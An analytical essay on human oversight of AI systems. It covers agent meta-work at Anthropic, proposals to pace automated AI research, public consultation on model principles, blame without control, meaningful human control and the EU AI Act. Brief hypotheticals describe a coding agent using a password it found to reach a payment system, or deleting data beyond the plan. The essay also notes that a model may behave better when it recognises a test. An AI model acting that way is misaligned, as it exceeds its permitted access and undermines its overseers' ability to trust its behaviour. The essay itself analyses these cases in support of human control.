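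Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Examples in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) include writing specifications for runs with many agents, reviewing agents' performance, and setting up one agent to sort the requests that others send. One engineer complained that agents make trivial and serious requests with the same urgency.

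Nobody at the company could read everything the agents write. At 250 words a minute, someone in marketing would need 12 hours to read a week's output, someone in finance 43, and someone in engineering and research 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Most of that text probably isn't worth reading, but an engineer has to decide what is worth reading before reading it.

The time agents spend waiting for people may not be wasted. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and an engineer who takes an hour to think about which experiment to run could be using the time well. Still, a company that sees its staff as the bottleneck has an obvious reason to make agents wait for them less.

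The people who stay may also be the last to have learned the work by doing it. The share of juniors among staff in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein objects that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the operators of automated plants. However, Anthropic is growing fast and may not be typical, and a company can stop hiring juniors for reasons that have little to do with agents.

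### Slowing down enough to take part

If people can't keep up with the research, one remedy is to slow it down. A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind, and would still face whatever its rivals built. Some people describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if none did. Others at the meeting Conitzer attended thought this description didn't fit the situation.

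*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, addresses the problem of acting alone. Its 1,171 signatories all work at frontier AI companies and include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they don't call for a stop or a pause. They also leave open when anyone should use these tools to slow down.

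Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

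Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude separated the start of full self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, the waits would total 84 days.

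Lifland (2026) is more favourable in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he wants a pause and an international agreement. His group's forecasting model predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the second assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

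A waiting period also doesn't involve people by itself. During those 14 days, Anthropic's older models can continue capabilities research. In that time, a researcher working 40 hours a week could read about a fifth of what her agents write in one week. The delay helps if the company uses it to work out what the new model does and what limits to place on it, which a small team can do without reading everything. It would help more if the company couldn't proceed until the team had worked out both.

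### What happened when Anthropic asked the public

So far, everyone with a part in building AI has worked for the companies that build it. Most people who will live with the results don't work at those companies, and a few projects have tried to give them a say in how models behave.

The best-documented case began in 2023 and is described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to write a new constitution, or list of principles, for an AI model. Anthropic's staff had put together the original. In Anthropic's method, called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices supply the reward for further training.

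The participants used Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. Each person saw short statements about how an AI should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass. They could also add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers wanted statements that both groups supported, so they ranked each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other 100. If 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one agree with a statement, 88.5% of people support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.64, although fewer people agree with it overall. This keeps the majority from simply outvoting a minority's objections. It also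 leaves out the questions that divide people most, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements and reworded the rest as instructions to a model. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

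The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, disability and religion. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. The two models reflected similar political views.

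So ordinary people's input changed how a model behaved, in some respects for the better. But Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025 with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to questions on which values differ, and to explain their rankings. The rankings mostly agreed with what the Model Spec implied. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff considered changes to the document and adopted only some of them. In January 2026 the company released CoVal, a public dataset that pairs prompts with criteria for judging the answers, drawn from what participants wrote.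 Developers could train models on these criteria, which would give people's reasons a more direct influence than editing a policy document does, but they are not required to.

### Is it participation if the company decides?

In both projects the company chose whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers. Critics had objected to this kind of arrangement before either project. In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and called consultation tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear.

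Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They point out that people already take part in building AI whenever they label images or leave data behind, often unpaid and without knowing it. They call it "participation-washing" when a short consultation is extractive in the same way, giving the company useful information and a better reputation but giving the participants no lasting influence.

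*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) examines who benefits from participation and who can refuse. One of its examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech for it in ten days, and it used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. The organisation kept control of the data, and uses a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from it. By contrast, the thousand Americans who voted on Anthropic's principles couldn't keep their statements from being used for other purposes, or require the company to use them at all.

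One reply is that influence without control is still worth having. The people who wrote those statements did participate, because training a model on the statements changed how it behaved. This is a fair answer to the claim that consultation never matters, but a weak one to Sloane and colleagues' complaint that the influence lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

A better reply is that it isn't clear who should have control. A thousand American adults have no mandate to decide how a model treats users in Kenya or Japan, and few of them could spend long on the question. It is much easier to say whose consent Te Hiku Media needs, because the community it serves has its own institutions, whereas the users of a general chatbot have none to represent them.

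Elected legislatures come closest to giving people binding power over AI companies, though only within their own borders. In a September 2026 letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing development. This was a request, like those made by participants in a consultation, but the lawmakers had already passed laws that the companies must obey, and they could pass more. Laws are a clumsy way to settle how a chatbot should discuss a contentious topic, though, so asking people directly is still useful.

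A company could partly satisfy the critics by giving up some of its discretion in advance. Before the vote, Anthropic could have promised to repeat it each year and to adopt every principle that scored above a certain level with both groups, unless it published a reason for refusing. The participants still couldn't have stopped a release, but they would have known before they started what their votes could change.

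## When is a person's role more than nominal?

People who vote on a model's principles can see afterwards whether the company used them. It can be harder to tell whether someone who signs off on an AI's decisions one at a time influences them at all.

Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI system to recommend which applicants should get help with their rent. No decision takes effect until a clerk signs it. She has thirty seconds for each one, and her screen shows a name, a score and a recommendation. She can open the applicant's file, but it takes five minutes to read. If she overrules the system, she has to write a report explaining why. When a family wrongly loses its support, the office finds her signature on the decision and reprimands her.

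A clerk who signs 120 decisions an hour is in the loop, since none takes effect without her signature, but the outcomes would be much the same if a machine stamped them. The main difference is that the office can blame her when a decision turns out to be wrong.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest an accident can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

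One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers mostly reported human error, meaning the operators' errors.

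The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had time to recover, but the aircraft's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot began to correct the stall. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish adds that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

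Elish objects that "human error" seldom includes the errors of designers and managers, who may have had more control over what happened than the operators or pilots did. She doesn't claim that the operators or pilots did nothing wrong.

Operators are not always blamed when an automated system causes an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands too quickly, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and that the machine gave the technicians no sign of it. People seem to blame the operator when an accident is sudden and public and they can see that she could have done something. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had misidentified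 her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

The housing clerk is in a bad position by this standard, because anyone can find her signature in a minute, but working out why the system misjudged a family could take months.

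This makes the "co-pilot" model of AI less reassuring. Sellen and Horvitz concede that putting a person in charge doesn't always improve outcomes, but say it makes explicit that the person is accountable. They also want systems that people can understand and question. Without such systems, making someone accountable mostly decides in advance who will take the blame.

### Control that can act at a distance

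Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent situations in which nobody is responsible for what a system does, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) calls responsibility gaps. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it gained wide support before anyone had worked out exactly what it meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define such control. They started from a philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise that a person in the street needs help but be unable to leave the house, so her behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the decision process to include machines,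 so that the housing office's "system" is the software together with the clerk and everyone else involved.

They set two conditions. The first is **tracking**, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them, and to respond differently if those reasons or facts were different. In one of their examples, a classifier seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly. But it was tracking the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

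The housing system could fail in the same way. Suppose it recommends refusing anyone with a gap in their rent payments, because most of those people have moved out. One applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital, which the city's rules allow. If the office would refuse her anyway, its decisions don't track that reason, however accurate they are on average. A clerk with time to read her file could make the whole system track it, even if the software didn't.

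The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case fails the condition because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

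The housing office may be in this position. The software company's engineers know that the model handles missed payments badly, but they expect a clerk to catch the mistakes. The clerk knows she will get the blame, but nobody has told her about the model's problem with missed payments. If no manager has connected what the engineers know with what the clerk knows, the office fails the tracing condition even though every decision has a signature.

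At the hotel, the engineer and the front-desk manager agree on a plan to rebuild the booking page, tell the agent to leave group bookings alone, and let it work for six hours without asking anything. This arrangement could meet both conditions. The engineer knows what the agent tends to get wrong and that she answers for the result, so its conduct traces back to her. The agent tracks the manager's reasons if it would act differently when those reasons required it. Suppose it discovers that the old page also stores guests' requests for wheelchair-accessible rooms, which nobody mentioned. It tracks what the manager cares about if it keeps that data or stops to ask, but not if it deletes the data because the approved plan said to remove the old page.

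As the clerk's case shows, approving every step isn't sufficient for meaningful control. It isn't necessary either, though some critics of autonomous weapons disagree and think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be close in time or space. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon behaves near civilians and whether an enemy could hack it. Similarly, an agreed plan for an agent gives people control only if they understood what the agent might do in carrying it out.

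Designers can also make tracking easier by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the hotel could give its agent a copy of the database without group bookings, which would be more reliable than expecting the agent to recognise them.

The account doesn't say whose reasons count, so the housing office might claim that its system tracks the city council's wish to save money. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack has it under control, and that is why she is guilty. It is also unclear how much understanding tracing requires. An office could name a director who had attended one two-hour briefing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably object, since they want somebody who is able and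 motivated to prevent harm, but they give no threshold.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the overseer rather than the whole system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default.
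- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible remedies to see when to act and how. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs this.

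A clerk who signs 120 decisions an hour has some power, because a decision stops if she refuses to sign. She lacks access to the information she needs, since thirty seconds isn't long enough to learn what a file says. Her self-control probably fades over a day at that pace. Her intention to correct errors may weaken too. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overruling a system may let through outputs they know are wrong if they don't think they could justify the change.

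According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If so, the clerk isn't responsible for most of the errors she signs, and the reprimand is unfair as well as useless. Elish's crumple zone can then be defined more precisely as any post whose holder gets more blame than these conditions support. People in such posts may sense that the blame is excessive. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

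The clerk still has some duties, though. Van den Hoven argues that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. The clerk can't read every file, but she can tell her manager that thirty seconds is too short. Once she does, more of the responsibility moves to the manager.

Both accounts find the clerk's role inadequate, but they can disagree about the hotel. If the engineer goes to bed while the agent works, the hotel may still have meaningful control, because she understood the agent, limited it and will answer for it. But nobody is effectively overseeing the agent while she sleeps, since she can't know what it is doing. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a bad decision as oversight, so she might make up for this the next morning by restoring a page, but she couldn't unsend an email to 4,000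 guests.

They also disagree about malice. Suppose a housing official has plenty of time, full access to the files and the power to overrule the system, and uses them to refuse applicants of one ethnic group. Sterz and colleagues would call this oversight ineffective because the official's intentions don't fit the role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the system is under meaningful human control and that the official is using that control to do wrong.

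Their account seems better for deciding who must answer for a system, and the four conditions for deciding whether a particular overseer's job is worth having. The fourth condition, good intentions, is the hardest to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

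### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the rules would probably cover the housing office but not the hotel's coding agent.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where feasible, the provider has to build the necessary measures into the product. It must also identify any measures that the deployer, the organisation using the system, should put in place. As appropriate to the situation, overseers must be able to:

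- understand the system's capacities and limits and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

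Much of this list matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. The power to override or stop a system corresponds to causal power, and the items on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias comes closest to self-control, though a person can know about the bias and still be too tired to resist it. The list contains little about fitting intentions.

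The Act also doesn't set a minimum time per decision. The housing office could buy software with an override button, give the clerk a morning's training that includes a slide on automation bias, and still allow her thirty seconds. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance rules in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. But Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" in Article 14 as a threshold that oversight measures meet only if they can reduce the risk. On that reading, the provider couldn't rely on a button that nobody has time to use, and the office would be failing to support its clerk. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that reading is right.

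They may not do so soon. The Act was originally due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026, and from a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems like the housing office's, and August 2028 for AI in products. The EU changed the timetable in 2026.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

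Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight or discretion. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but the evidence he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Requiring an overseer therefore makes a flawed system look safe enough to use without fixing it. It also lets the agency and the software company blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

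Green wants to reverse the burden of proof rather than have governments let algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for that decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed. In some studies operators did catch automated errors, and training people on examples of a system's mistakes can help them notice later ones. Better designs may also help. In one, called conformal prediction, the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people who could choose only from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

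This could give the clerk enough time to read each file. If nine cases in ten produced a single answer, she would get 12 cases an hour instead of 120, or five minutes for each. But if the chosen probability is 95%, as many as six of the original 120 sets may not contain the right answer. When one of those sets has a single answer, she never sees the case, and when it has several, she isn't allowed to give the right one. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new applicants resemble the old ones.

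An appeals officer would serve a family that has lost its support better than the clerk would, because the clerk's signature may make it look as though somebody had already considered the original decision. This weakens another possible reply, that an unreliable overseer is better than none because the family at least has a person to appeal to.

Green's criticism seems right about rules that only require a person to be present. It has less force against rules that require proof that the person can do the job, since that is roughly what he proposes. Article 14 falls somewhere between the two, and much depends on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively". People did poorly at catching dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that regulators shouldn't simply take a company's word that its oversight is effective.

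### A rule for the model instead of the person

A company can also try to protect human control by shaping how its models behave. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The code covers the models Microsoft develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

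THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose the hotel's agent can't finish the booking page without access to the payment system, and it finds an administrator's password in an old file. An agent that put the task first might use the password. Under Microsoft's ranking, the hotel's agent should stop and report that the page isn't finished. This would help the hotel even if nobody was watching, which an approval prompt can't do.

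Of the four conditions, such a rule mainly protects causal power, because the model should stop when someone tells it to. But the rule doesn't help anyone judge when to stop it. Even with a perfectly obedient model, the housing clerk's refusal would take effect, but she would still have no time to find out when to refuse. How well a written rule works also depends on the training based on it.

### What an auditor could measure

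The rate at which people overrule the system is the easiest measure to collect, but it is very weak evidence of whether their role is more than nominal. A clerk who overrules 1% of recommendations may be careless, or the system may be right 99% of the time. If regulators set a target for this rate, offices could meet it by overruling recommendations at random.

The time available for each case is more informative. The clerk has thirty seconds per case and needs five minutes to read a file, so she can read at most one file in ten, and only if she spends no time on the other nine. An auditor could work this out from the office's records without interviewing anybody.

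Power is also fairly easy to test. An auditor can press the stop button and time how long the system takes to stop, or check whether a sample of the clerk's refusals held. To find out whether having to write reports discourages her from overruling the system, the office could drop the requirement for a month and see whether she overrules more of the recommendations that later turn out to be wrong.

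The auditor can test the clerk's access and attention by planting errors, in this case invented applications with wrong recommendations. The auditor would compare how many the clerk catches early in the day with how many she catches late in the day. The test needs many planted errors, because even if she caught all of 20, her true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The auditor should also count the correct recommendations that the clerk overrules.

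An auditor can test tracking with pairs of applications that differ in one fact. The decision should change if the reason for a missed payment changes from moving out to a hospital stay, but not if only the applicant's surname changes. The auditor would have to send the pairs through the whole office, including the clerk, because the software is only part of the system. For an agent like Microsoft's, the auditor could set tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it gives up instead. These results are less certain, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

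To test for tracing, the auditor could ask the office who answers for the system, then show that person 30 past cases and ask which ones the system probably got wrong. Someone who does no better than chance doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for it. The auditor could also check whether that person agreed in writing to be responsible, and whether the office's last few reprimands went to them or to the clerk.

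These tests could show the office that it has to choose between giving the clerk far fewer cases and the time to read them, or replacing her signature on the decisions with the name of the manager who chose the system. They can't settle whether the city's rules on rent are fair, or what the clerk privately wants.
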